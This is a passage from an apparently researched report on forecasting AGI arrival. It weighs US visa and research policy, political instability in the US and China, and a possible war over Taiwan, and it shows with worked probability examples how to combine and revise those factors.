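Immigration rules can change where researchers work more easily than how many there are. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. A leading AI company can afford the fee for a researcher it pays several times as much, but a university or small start-up may not be able to. Large developers can also employ people in their foreign offices, although some researchers would join a rival instead.

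In the time-horizon model, growth in the number of human researchers accounts for about 10% of progress. If visa rules halved that growth and nothing made up for it, AI would progress about 5% more slowly. A milestone due in five years would arrive about three months late. The delay would be longer if the rules kept out a few exceptional people whom companies couldn't replace.

Cuts to public research take longer to affect AI. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computing research at American universities. Congress rejected most of the cut, so a forecaster who treated the proposal as settled policy would have been wrong within a year.

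Even if Congress approved a cut to public research funding, the cut would have little effect on a forecast for 2028, because companies now pay for most work on the largest models. It could matter more by the 2040s. Gross and Sampat's study of wartime research found that some gains from public funding appeared one or two decades later, and universities train many of the people AI companies hire.

### Government stakes and disputes with companies

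The federal government can also influence AI as an owner or a customer. Its 10% stake in Intel gives it a reason to help the company survive and win orders. That could eventually reduce US dependence on Taiwan for chips, but a forecaster has no reason to raise the projection for compute until Intel makes more AI chips than it would have without the government's help.

A dispute between the government and an AI company may have little effect on AI progress. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models. The next month Patel still expected Anthropic to more than double its computing capacity by the end of the year. Private customers and investors can make up for the loss of a government contract, but they could do much less if a government stopped the company from buying chips or renting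 data centres.

### Why current policy is a poor guide to 2035

Federal AI policy has changed direction several times since 2023.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order on his first day in office |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
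| September 2026 | Trump signs a voluntary safety accord with six companies |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress and promise binding rules |

Even the federal body that tests models has been renamed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and most recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The export rules for AI chips changed direction just as often.

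By the start of 2035 Americans will have voted in four more federal elections, two of them for president. Suppose policy is either permissive or restrictive, and each election has a chance *p* of switching it. The chance that policy is the same after *n* elections as it is now is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 30%, that chance is 70% after one election but only 51% after four. Current policy would then barely help predict policy in 2035. Real policies are more varied than this, and some last for decades, but *p* would have to be much lower to justify assuming that today's rules will still apply in 2035. Even if *p* is 10%, the chance after four elections is only 70%.

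For the years after 2028, averaging over several possible policies is better than assuming one. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% chance to permissive policy, 40% to rules that delay AGI by three months, and 10% to rules that delay it by a year. The expected delay is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 months.

The trend formed while developers faced few binding rules and many states offered them tax breaks, so the forecaster should add most of the 2.4 months. A future government could also speed up AI development by opening federal land to data centres or approving power plants faster. If the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of probability from the permissive case to a policy that brings AGI three months earlier, the expected delay falls to 1.8 months.

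## Allowing for serious political instability

When ordinary US politics changes the rules for AI companies, they can sue over a lost permit or wait for the next election if they dislike a law. Those remedies may fail during serious political instability, which includes a contested transfer of power, sustained political violence, and the loss of independent courts or secure property rights. In China, the closest equivalent to a contested election is a disputed succession.

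A forecaster can handle policy changes by averaging over a few likely policies, because elections come on a known schedule and most policies have roughly predictable effects. A constitutional crisis is harder to handle this way because the United States has had very few, and a single crisis could affect money, staff and regulation at the same time. A forecaster would do better to estimate a rough rate from history, use crises in other countries to gauge the damage, and keep the result as a separate scenario.

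Three of the 60 US presidential elections up to 2024 led to a seriously contested transfer of power. Southern states seceded after the 1860 election, both parties claimed victory in 1876, and Donald Trump's supporters attacked Congress after he lost in 2020. That is 5% of elections, or a little over 1% a year, though other ways of counting could give half or twice as much. The risk is concentrated in the months after a presidential election. The next transfer is due in January 2029, so anyone who expects AGI before then can mostly ignore this form of instability.

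### What instability does to growth and investment

The main cross-country studies are about economic growth, not AI. Alesina, Özler and colleagues (1996) examined 113 countries between 1950 and 1982. They defined instability as the propensity of a government to fall, whether by an election, a coup or other means. Because a weak economy can also bring down a government, they estimated two equations together. In simplified form,

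growth = *a* × *c* + other causes of growth,

*c* = *b* × growth + other causes of government change,

where *c* is the unobserved propensity for the government to change. To separate the two effects, they needed causes that appear in only one equation. They used primary-school enrolment for growth, and recent changes of ministers or governments for instability.

The working-paper version, *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (1992), puts *a* at −0.014. This means that raising the yearly chance of a change of government from the average of 28% to about 66% would lower growth per person by 1.4 percentage points a year, a large effect given that average growth was only 2.4%. One change of government also made another more likely, so a forecaster should expect instability to last for more than a year once it begins.

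John Londregan and Keith Poole had used the same statistical method to study coups, but found no evidence that coups reduced growth. Alesina and colleagues did find a reduction when they studied coups alone, and attribute the difference mainly to having accounted for more of the other influences on growth. Arezki and Fetzer (2019), who measured the stability of governments in more than 150 countries, accept that instability is associated with slower growth but say little is known about what causes the instability.

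Aisen and Veiga (2013), in *How does political instability affect economic growth?*, studied up to 169 countries in five-year periods from 1960 to 2004. They found that instability mainly slowed productivity growth, and had smaller effects on the accumulation of capital and skills. If instability affects AI the same way, forecasters who lower only their estimates of chip spending will underestimate the damage, because researchers would also get less from the chips they have.

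These studies give little evidence that less democratic countries necessarily grow more slowly. Alesina and colleagues found no clear difference in growth between democracies and dictatorships. Aisen and Veiga (2011), in their working-paper version, report that economic freedom helped growth while democracy may have slightly reduced it. An orderly move towards authoritarian rule might therefore harm investment less than a chaotic struggle for power, if companies could still rely on their contracts.

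Policy uncertainty is a milder problem, but the American evidence about it is better. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, counted articles in ten US newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". When their index rose by as much as it did between 2005–06 and 2011–12, investment later fell by about 6%, industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%.

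Uncertainty may not have caused all of that fall, since a weak economy also makes policy less predictable. But companies that sold more to the government cut investment more when uncertainty rose, which makes a causal effect more plausible. The usual explanation is that companies gain by postponing projects that would be expensive to undo. They can make up some of the lost investment once the uncertainty passes.

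Dramatic political news does not always have this effect. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the federal government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and their index did not rise much.

### Whether these results apply to the United States

Most of the countries in the large samples are much poorer than the United States. Only 21 of the 113 countries that Alesina and colleagues studied were industrial, and those 21 changed government more often than the rest, in 39% of years. They still grew slightly faster than average, at 2.9% a year. This shows that frequent changes of government can be a normal part of a stable democracy, but it does not refute the main result, which allows for other differences between countries.

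Milder instability also has less certain effects. Bleaney and Appleton (2021) describe a consensus that armed conflict and political assassinations reduce growth, but call the evidence on less drastic instability "somewhat less clear". They discuss results from the economist Richard Jong-A-Pin, who separated instability into four kinds and found that only crises of the regime itself reliably lowered growth.

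American investors also have fewer safe places to move their money. When a small country becomes unstable, its citizens can move their savings to New York. Even when a dispute over the federal debt limit led a rating agency to downgrade US government bonds in 2011, investors responded by buying more of them. But weaker courts may do more harm in the United States than elsewhere, because its AI companies depend on long contracts for chips, electricity and data centres.

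The most relevant evidence is *The Relationship between Political Instability and Economic Growth in Advanced Economies* (Dirks and Schmidt, 2023), which covers 34 advanced economies, including the United States, from 1996 to 2020. It measures instability by combining expert ratings of how likely a government is to be overthrown or destabilised by violent or unconstitutional means. It then estimates how the economy develops after instability suddenly rises by one standard deviation.

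| Result after five years | Main estimate | Allowing for global recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About 10% lower | About 7% lower |
| GDP | About 7% lower | About 4% lower |

To test whether instability caused the fall in GDP, Dirks and Schmidt also looked at instability that spread from culturally similar countries, and again found lower GDP. But they adjusted for recessions only in 2008–09 and 2020. The highest instability in their sample was in southern Europe after the debt crisis that began around 2010, when those economies were shrinking for other reasons. The true effect of instability could therefore be smaller than they estimated.

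If a similar shock cut spending on AI by 10%, compute would fall about six weeks behind, and AI progress three to six weeks.

A constitutional crisis could do more damage than the shocks in this sample. Suppose it frightens investors enough that purchases of AI chips stay at the previous year's level for a year instead of growing 2.6 times. Installed compute would then grow 1.6 times instead of 2.6 and fall six months behind. AI progress would fall three to six months behind, depending on how much of it comes from compute. This assumes that developers in other countries do not buy the unsold chips.

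### How stable American democracy is

Democracy ratings for the United States fell in 2025, but by different amounts. The most negative rating is from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that asks experts to rate countries' institutions. Pew Research Center compares V-Dem's main index with ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU).

| Rating | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
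|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0–1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0–1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU | 0–10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The first fall was about three times as large as any other country's that year and left the United States 51st of 179 countries. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey specialists on US democracy, also recorded a drop in its average rating, from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, early in Trump's second term.

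V-Dem's liberal index covers more than elections. Its formula is

¼ *E*<sup>1.585</sup> + ¼ *L* + ½ *E*<sup>1.585</sup> × *L*,

where *E* is the electoral index and *L* measures equality before the law and the power of courts and the legislature to restrain the government. Solving for *L* gives a fall from about 0.89 to 0.74, which accounts for roughly half of the overall decline. This part matters most for AI companies, because they need courts that can stop a government from taking their property or cancelling their contracts.

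V-Dem also reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. Democracy Without Borders notes that such classifications are less certain for countries near the threshold between categories. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*, which also describes the US decline as alarming, points out that an electoral democracy still has free and fair elections. The downgrade therefore does not mean that the US government can no longer be voted out.

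Critics ask whether expert ratings exaggerate democratic decline, since experts may be influenced by alarming news or their own politics. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline worldwide. But a president can weaken courts and agencies without cancelling an election, so election results could fail to show the change that matters to an investor.

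V-Dem's experts rate elections only in national election years, so they did not rate US elections again in 2025. V-Dem researcher Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterms "a critical test". Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which is good evidence that the opposition can still win, but weaker evidence about January 2029, when the presidency will be at stake.

These ratings don't give the probability of a crisis, but a reasonable estimate is a 5–15% chance of a seriously contested transfer of power in 2029. The low end comes from the historical record, and the high end allows for the recent attack on Congress and weaker checks on the president. Most such disputes would probably end before they stopped much investment. If one in five caused a severe disruption, the chance of a severe disruption would be 1–3%.

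### Turchin's forecast of instability

Peter Turchin, a scientist who applies mathematical models to history, forecast in 2010 that political instability in the United States and western Europe would peak around 2020. *Using AI to model future societal instability*, by Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, describes his central idea as "elite overproduction", in which more people want positions of wealth and power than a society can offer, and some of those who miss out turn against the established elite. Falling living standards give them followers, and a government with large debts and little public trust is less able to respond.

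Turchin later expressed this as a political stress index,

Ψ = *M* × *E* × *S*,

where *M* is the potential for mass unrest, *E* is competition within the elite and *S* is the financial weakness of the state. *M* rises when wages fall relative to average income and when many young people live in cities. Since the index multiplies the three factors, it more than triples if each rises by half. Turchin's original forecast also relied on a pattern of US violence, which had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

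In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev compared Turchin's forecast with records of protests and riots, and found that both had risen sharply in the United States and several European countries. The attack on Congress came a few months later. Turchin made the forecast before Trump entered politics, so it deserves some credit.

Zeng and colleagues agree that inequality creates political tension and that Trump's presidency was destabilising. But they note that scholars disagree about what caused the rise of populism. Ralph Schroeder, for example, traces it to the end of the post-war economic boom in the 1970s and 1980s. Their model focuses on taxes and spending. It predicts that ageing countries will have more trouble paying for pensions and health care, which could cause social tension without a breakdown of the state.

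Turchin's success is also hard to score because he gave no probability, the pattern had only three previous peaks, and "instability" could cover anything from large protests to civil war. Suppose a forecaster gave his theory a 20% chance of being right, and thought rising unrest was 90% likely if it was right and 50% likely otherwise. Seeing unrest rise should then increase their confidence in the theory from 20% to 31%. That might justify a somewhat higher estimate of unrest, but the theory still doesn't provide a yearly probability of a crisis that would interrupt AI development.

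### How a crisis could affect AI

A crisis could slow AI investment less than investment in other industries, because a developer that waits may lose customers to competitors, and a company can resell chips more easily than an unfinished factory. But lenders might be more cautious, especially with developers that need several more years of outside money.

Political instability could lead foreign researchers to leave the United States or never come. After the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, many moved to the United States, and Petra Moser and colleagues found that US patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Researchers who left an unstable America might help Britain or Canada in the same way. In the time-horizon model with human researchers, AI progress would slow by only about 10% even if the number of researchers stopped growing, although losing exceptional people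 could matter more.

A president might also seize an AI laboratory. In April 1952 Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. If courts lost their independence, an AI company could not count on the same protection. The government could control a laboratory without owning it, by threatening its contracts or prosecuting its managers.

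Seizure could either speed up or delay AGI. Merging several companies' chips could bring AGI six months to a year sooner, as in a government-led race. But investors might stop funding the remaining companies, and researchers might refuse to work for the new management. Seizure would affect who controls AGI much more clearly than when it arrives.

Chinese competition limits how long American turmoil alone could delay the first AGI. Even if every US developer stopped for a year, the delay would be roughly six and a half months, which is how far China currently lags behind the US.

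Congress would have less time for AI safety during a fight over the presidency. Suppose a rule would delay AGI by three months, and a crisis cuts the chance of its adoption from 40% to 20%. AGI would then arrive 0.6 months sooner on average, but with less testing. This would partly offset the delay from lost investment.

Rival governments might act while Washington was distracted by a contested transfer of power. If such a transfer doubled the chance of a blockade of Taiwan, treating the two risks as independent would halve the estimated chance of both happening. China did not use the turmoil of the 2020–21 transfer to attack Taiwan, but that period is limited evidence of a different danger, that the two governments could stumble into a conflict neither wanted. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart twice because intelligence suggested that Beijing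 feared an American attack.

There is a good case that AI would keep advancing through all but the worst crises. Investors have evidently cared more about demand for AI than about the condition of American democracy. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, the year V-Dem's rating of American democracy fell steeply, and American cloud companies spent even more in 2026. They also increased their spending in 2021, after the attack on Congress.

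This evidence covers only turmoil that left AI companies' property and contracts largely intact. It also can't show how much those companies would have invested in a calmer country. A forecaster can reasonably ignore the kind of political unrest seen since 2020, because the AI trend formed during it, but should keep a small allowance for something worse. A 3% chance of a six-month delay pushes the average date back by only about five days. The allowance matters mainly to people planning for rare disasters, or to those who fear that a crisis in Washington and one over Taiwan would happen at the same time.

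### Political instability in China

China's AI industry has grown without independent courts, so AI progress does not require them. But insecure property rights can still hurt technology companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Founders and investors learned that the state could take away a large expected profit at short notice.

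Xi Jinping, who is 73, removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has not named a successor. A man of his age in a rich country has roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year. Allowing for excellent medical care, that suggests a 10–15% chance that Xi will die within five years. A serious illness could also start a power struggle. But a disputed succession could be settled quickly. Mao Zedong's successor had his own main rivals arrested within a month of Mao's death in September 1976.

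The military purges of 2026 could mean that Xi is strong enough to remove anyone or that he no longer trusts his generals. Neither explanation implies that the government is about to fall. The purges affect AI less directly than a succession would, because the generals do not run AI companies or decide how many chips those companies can buy.

Economic weakness is slower but easier to predict. Zeng and colleagues use projections in which the working-age share of China's population falls by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. A fall from 73% to 58% would nearly double the number of children and old people per working-age person. Zeng and colleagues expect this to cause a crisis in public spending, which could leave less money for AI by the 2040s. But the shortage of workers could also give Beijing a stronger reason to pay for AI that does their work.

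Turmoil in China would hardly change the date of the first AGI while American developers are ahead. It would mostly lengthen their lead, from six and a half months to about a year if Chinese developers lost six months of progress. The effect on Taiwan is harder to judge. A new leader might avoid a war while he secured his position, or threaten one to win support from nationalists. A succession is therefore a reason to widen the range of estimates for a conflict, but not to shift it in either direction.

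## Combining the factors in one forecast and revising it

To combine a baseline forecast with a possible shock, a forecaster estimates how likely the shock is to come before AGI, and when AGI would arrive if the shock came first. The example below does this for a war over Taiwan and then adds the other political factors. Its numbers are illustrative.

### A baseline and one shock

The baseline starts on 1 January 2027. It gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 70% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2036. Within each interval, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

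Suppose a war has a constant hazard of 3% a year and would delay AGI by three years if it started before AGI arrived. That delay is within the range estimated earlier for a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories. Finding the new chance of AGI by the end of 2030 takes four steps.

1. The baseline gives a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives in 2027. Even three years late, it would arrive by the end of 2030, so a war can't remove this part.
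2. The other 37.5 percentage points are for AGI due between 2028 and 2030. In these cases AGI meets the deadline only if no war comes first.
3. On average, AGI in these cases is due two and a half years after the start. At 3% a year, the chance of no war in that time is *e*<sup>−0.03 × 2.5</sup>, or 92.8%.
4. The total is 12.5 + 0.928 × 37.5, or about 47%.

For any deadline *T*, hazard *h* and delay *d*, the chance of AGI by the deadline is

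*P*(*T*) = *F*(*T* − *d*) + ∫ *f*(*a*) × *e*<sup>−*ha*</sup> d*a*, with *a* running from *T* − *d* to *T*,

where *F* is the baseline's cumulative probability and *f* is the probability per year around time *a*. The first term covers AGI due early enough to survive the delay, and the second covers AGI that needs peace until it arrives.

| AGI by the end of | Baseline | War at 3% a year | War at 10% a year | War starts on 1 January 2028 |
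|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 24% | 23% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 47% | 42% | 12.5% |
| 2033 | 70% | 67% | 62% | 50% |
| 2036 | 80% | 78% | 74% | 70% |

A 3% annual chance of war lowers the 2030 figure by only three points and moves the median about five months later. A war that starts on 1 January 2028 lowers the figure to 12.5% and moves the median three years later, to the end of 2033. The average forecast changes little because the chance of a war by the end of 2030 is only 11%.

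A forecaster should publish the conditional forecast alongside the 47%, because a reader who sees only the 47% could easily conclude that Taiwan hardly matters. Someone choosing a single planning date might be right to ignore a three-point change, but a government that wants to know what to do if war breaks out needs the conditional forecast.

The 10% column is deliberately severe, since the earlier estimates put an invasion at no more than 5% a year. The chance of a blockade or something worse could be as high as 10% a year, but a blockade that leaves the factories intact should cause a shorter delay. With a one-year delay, a 10% hazard gives a 46% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, close to the 47% for the rarer and more damaging war. But if the shock came on 1 January 2028, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be 37.5% for the milder shock and 12.5% for the war.

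### When AGI is already close

A full three-year delay is too long if developers have almost reached AGI when the war starts. A company two months from AGI would already have nearly all the chips it needed, but under the calculation it would still take three years and two months. The 12.5% in the last column is entirely the chance that AGI arrived in 2027, before the war, because the calculation sets the probability of AGI to zero for the three years after the war starts.

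A more realistic rule is that AI progresses at half its normal pace during the war. This would happen if compute stopped growing while algorithms, which supply half of progress, kept improving as before. AGI that was due *r* years after the start of the war would then arrive *r* years late, up to the maximum of three:

delay = min(*r*, 3) years.

With this rule, a war on 1 January 2028 leaves a 31% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The figures for 2033 and 2036 don't change. The overall 2030 forecast, at 3% a year, rises from 47% to 49%. The choice of rule therefore matters most for people who expect AGI soon, and a fixed delay taken from a study of the whole chip industry is a poor choice for them.

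### Adding the other factors

The table below adds the illustrative estimates for US-China relations and US policy from earlier sections. It treats each factor separately and assumes each one takes full effect before AGI is due. For Taiwan, it keeps the fixed three-year delay.

| Event | Chance by the end of 2030 | Effect on AGI | 2030 forecast if it happens | Change in the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
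| War over Taiwan | 11% | Three years later | 12.5% if it starts on 1 January 2028 | −2.7 points |
| Government-led race | 25% | Eight months sooner | 54% | +1.1 |
| Negotiated limit | 12% | A year later | 37.5% | −1.5 |
| Sabotage or open conflict | 6% | Six months later | 44% | −0.4 |
| Moderate US rules on AI | 40% | Three months later | 47% | −1.3 |
| Strict US rules on AI | 10% | A year later | 37.5% | −1.3 |
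| US policy that helps developers | 20% | Three months sooner | 52% | +0.3 |

The changes add up to almost six points, which gives a 44% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Adding them is accurate enough because each is small. Export controls and political instability would change the result by about half a point at most.

Some of these events overlap. Washington might adopt strict rules only as part of a deal with Beijing, in which case the table counts one slowdown twice. Removing the duplicate raises the forecast from 44% to about 46%. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so quoting either figure to a decimal place would be misleading.

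### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combined technical and political factors by listing ten conditions, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's contest on AI timelines and risk, but it was not among the winners.

Their milestone, transformative AGI, is much harder to reach than AGI as defined here because it has to perform nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. A system would not qualify if it could do any office job but cost more than the staff.

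| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn new tasks fast enough | 40% |
| Running them costs no more than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies can make capable, cheap robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| *All five technical conditions* | *1.1%* |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
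| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| An economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| *All five derailments avoided* | *38%* |
| *All ten conditions* | *0.4%* |

The 70% chance that war doesn't derail transformative AGI comes from a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it.

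Their 40% chance of a severe war over twenty years is not extreme. It equals a hazard of about 2.6% a year, which is within the 1–5% estimated earlier for an invasion. The 75% depends much more on their other views. A war that delays AGI by three years makes it miss a 2043 deadline only if AGI was due in the three years before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the technical conditions are very unlikely to be met by 2043, so if AGI does arrive by then, it will probably be shortly before the deadline. A delay of a few years would then often make it miss.

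A forecaster who expects AGI around 2030 can't use Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% chance that war won't derail it. Multiplying the worked example's 50% by that figure would give 35%, while the correct calculation at a similar hazard gives 47%. Multiplying by all five of their derailment factors would give 19%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advise readers who expect AGI in five to ten years to cut the odds of derailment substantially.

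### Whether multiplying ten factors is a trick

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten conditions at 60% each give 0.6%, even if the forecaster chose 60% only to sound cautious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to this concern in a section headed "Is our framework a trick?"

Their defence is that each probability is conditional on the others. For two conditions *A* and *B*, the rule is

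*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*),

which is correct whether or not *A* and *B* are independent. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they say that some of their figures would be far lower without the conditions, because progress towards AGI would speed up the later steps. Likewise, the derailment figures assume a world that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI in time.

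The method can also produce larger probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. Sanders guesses about 3% by 2053, and considers AGI by 2043 far more likely than transformative AGI by then.

So the multiplication is valid, but making each estimate properly conditional is hard. A critic in another discussion of the paper objected that the factors are positively correlated, which makes their joint probability higher than a simple product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that an AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it. They had allowed for help from its predecessors, such as better narrow AI, but did not expect these to cause explosive growth in the construction of factories and power plants.

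The war factor shows how easy it is to forget what a probability is conditional on. By that stage, the calculation already assumes that chip production has grown massively. Much of the new production would probably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage than it would today. When a critic pointed this out, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Similarly, if AI has already met all the technical conditions in time, governments are less likely to have regulated it heavily.

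Another objection is that success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms could run on fewer chips, and cheaper chips could make inefficient algorithms affordable. The critic in the main discussion compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring every number to be above its own average. That gives 1/32, but the correct answer for normally distributed numbers is 1/2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making that mistake, and they do discuss algorithms that are more efficient than the brain. But a list of ten requirements makes it easy to overlook such substitutes.

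### What has happened since 2023

The technical factors account for most of the low result. They reduce the probability from 100% to about 1%, and the derailments then reduce it to 0.4%. The technical estimates are therefore the first place to look for anyone who disagrees with the 0.4% forecast.

AI progress since 2023 makes several of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities look too low. They gave a 60% chance that developers would find suitable algorithms by 2043. By November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. AI had not yet done so, and the forecast excludes physical work, but it is based on measurements of AI systems that did not exist in 2023.

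The 40% for fast learning depends partly on how easily AI systems can practise. Critics argued that thousands of copies could practise in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that this works for board games, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but less well for tasks such as driving, where companies need costly real-world trials. The rapid growth of time horizons supports the critics on software tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as teaching a child to swim, an example from the discussion.

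The $25-an-hour condition has the lowest probability, 16%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their cost estimate partly on the computing done by the human brain. The critic thought they had greatly overestimated the computing that AI would need, and read their figures as implying that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should behave like a brain with about a thousand neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they did not believe this. A simpler check is to use recent chip prices. The highest rent that Patel reported for an Nvidia H100 was $2.40 an hour, so $25 pays for about ten of these chips for an hour. Ten chips can already serve many users of a language model at once, so for mental work 16% now looks much too low. Nobody yet knows how much computing a system would need to match people at every task.

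Chip production has also grown quickly. The paper cites growth of about 50% a year at Nvidia, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. These figures are a reason to raise the 46%, although they measure different things and a few fast years do not guarantee massive growth until 2043. The factor for cheap robots needs its own evidence, because progress in language models has little bearing on it.

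If a forecaster raised the five technical factors to 95%, 80%, 60%, 60% and 80%, their product would be 22% instead of 1%. Politics would then matter more, because the original paper's derailment factors would remove about 14 percentage points instead of less than one. Those factors would also be too severe, because faster technical progress leaves less time for a derailment.

### Common errors in combining factors

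Treating related factors as independent can bias a forecast in either direction. If two technical breakthroughs each have a 50% chance, multiplying gives a 25% chance of both. But if the first would raise the chance of the second to 80%, the correct figure is 40%. With shocks, the usual mistake is subtracting the same damage twice. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a deep recession, so a forecaster who adds a separate chance of a depression should include only depressions with other causes. Delays can also overlap. A one-year pause in training might add little to a three-year delay if developers had no new chips to train on.

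Forecasters can also mistakenly subtract a disruption that the baseline already includes. If the 50% for 2030 came from a crowd that had allowed for war, lowering it to 47% would count the war twice. The same applies to export controls and ordinary changes of government that the trend already reflects.

A third error is to treat every shock as a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five ways politics, disease or economics could slow AI down, but none in which such events could speed it up. One critic considered three events that might speed up a timeline that was otherwise too slow: an international race, help from an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI before 2043, the total probability rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

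The 5% figures were only examples and are probably too high, because an investment boom is unlikely to make up for AI being decades behind schedule. But when the starting probability is 1%, even small chances of acceleration have a large effect. In the worked example, where AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, a government-led race adds about one percentage point.

A constant hazard leaves out the possibility that AI progress makes conflict more likely as AGI approaches. If the hazard in the example is 3% a year but rises to 9% in the last two years before AGI is due, the 2030 forecast is 44% instead of 47%. With the half-pace rule, it is 47% instead of 49%. The drop is smaller because a war that starts late has less time to cause delay.

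This effect makes the timing of AGI and the risk of war depend on each other. If a surprisingly good new model leads a forecaster to expect AGI sooner, there are fewer years in which a war could start for other reasons, but the forecaster may also need to raise the yearly risk of a war about AI. These changes have opposite effects, so the total chance of war before AGI might hardly change.

### How to revise the forecast

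When political news arrives, a forecaster can trace it through the same calculation instead of guessing at a new date for AGI.

1. Write questions with dates and a clear test for the answer.
2. List the indicators for each factor before they appear, and decide which number each one would change.
3. When an indicator appears, ask how much more likely it would be if the risk were high than if it were low.
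4. Change the hazard or the delay accordingly, then recalculate the forecast.
5. Record the old number, the new number and the reason.

In any forecast, Dardaman and Gupta set a question with clear criteria before anyone offers a number. "Will there be a crisis over Taiwan?" is too vague. A better question is whether Chinese forces will stop most cargo flights and ships from leaving Taiwan for at least 30 days in a row, starting before 1 January 2029. A second question can then ask whether, if that happens, AI companies will bring less than half as much new compute into use over the next year as they did over the previous one. The answer to the first question gives the hazard, and the answer to the second is evidence about the delay. A forecaster can answer the second question without knowing how likely a blockade is.

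Tetlock's team arranges such questions about AI in conditional trees, according to Dardaman and Gupta, to help experts find out where they disagree.

| Factor | Indicator | Number to change |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over Taiwan | China starts inspecting cargo ships, or insurers stop covering voyages to Taiwan | Raise the hazard |
| Dependence on Taiwan | Amkor packages AI accelerators in Arizona in large numbers | Shorten the delay |
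| US-China relations | Both governments admit inspectors to their data centres | Raise the chance of a negotiated limit |
| US policy | Congress requires approval for models that companies use only internally | Lengthen the delay from US rules |
| US political stability | Officials defy a final court ruling on the 2028 election | Raise the chance of a severe disruption |

Some indicators could either raise or lower the hazard. Beijing would like Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence. Such a statement could lead China to expect less American resistance to an attack, or reassure it that it can wait. A forecaster who can't decide in advance which effect is larger should not change the hazard in response to the new wording. The question did not arise in November 2026. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that, by China's account, Donald Trump repeated the usual American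 formula that Washington "does not support" independence.

Time alone also changes the forecast. If 2027 passes with neither AGI nor a war, the baseline chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 43%, because one of the four years has gone. The forecast that includes a 3% annual chance of war falls from 47% to 41%. A forecaster should make this correction first, or they may wrongly attribute the drop to politics.

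### The naval drills of November 2026

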